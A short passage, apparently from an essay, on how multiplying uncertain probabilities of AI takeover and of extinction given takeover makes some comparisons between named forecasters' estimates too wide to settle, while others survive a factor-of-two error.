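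The objection is strongest when an estimate comes from multiplying uncertain probabilities. Suppose Shlegeris's chance of takeover could reasonably be anywhere from 25 to 45 percent, and the chance of extinction given takeover anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. The product then ranges from 2.5 to 22.5 percent, which is too wide to show whether he or Hubinger is more worried about extinction. The comparison between Shapira and Smith holds even if both estimates are off by a factor of two. If Shapira's 50 percent were really 25 and Smith's 10 percent were really 20, Shapira would still be the more pessimistic of the two and the one who expects no survivors.
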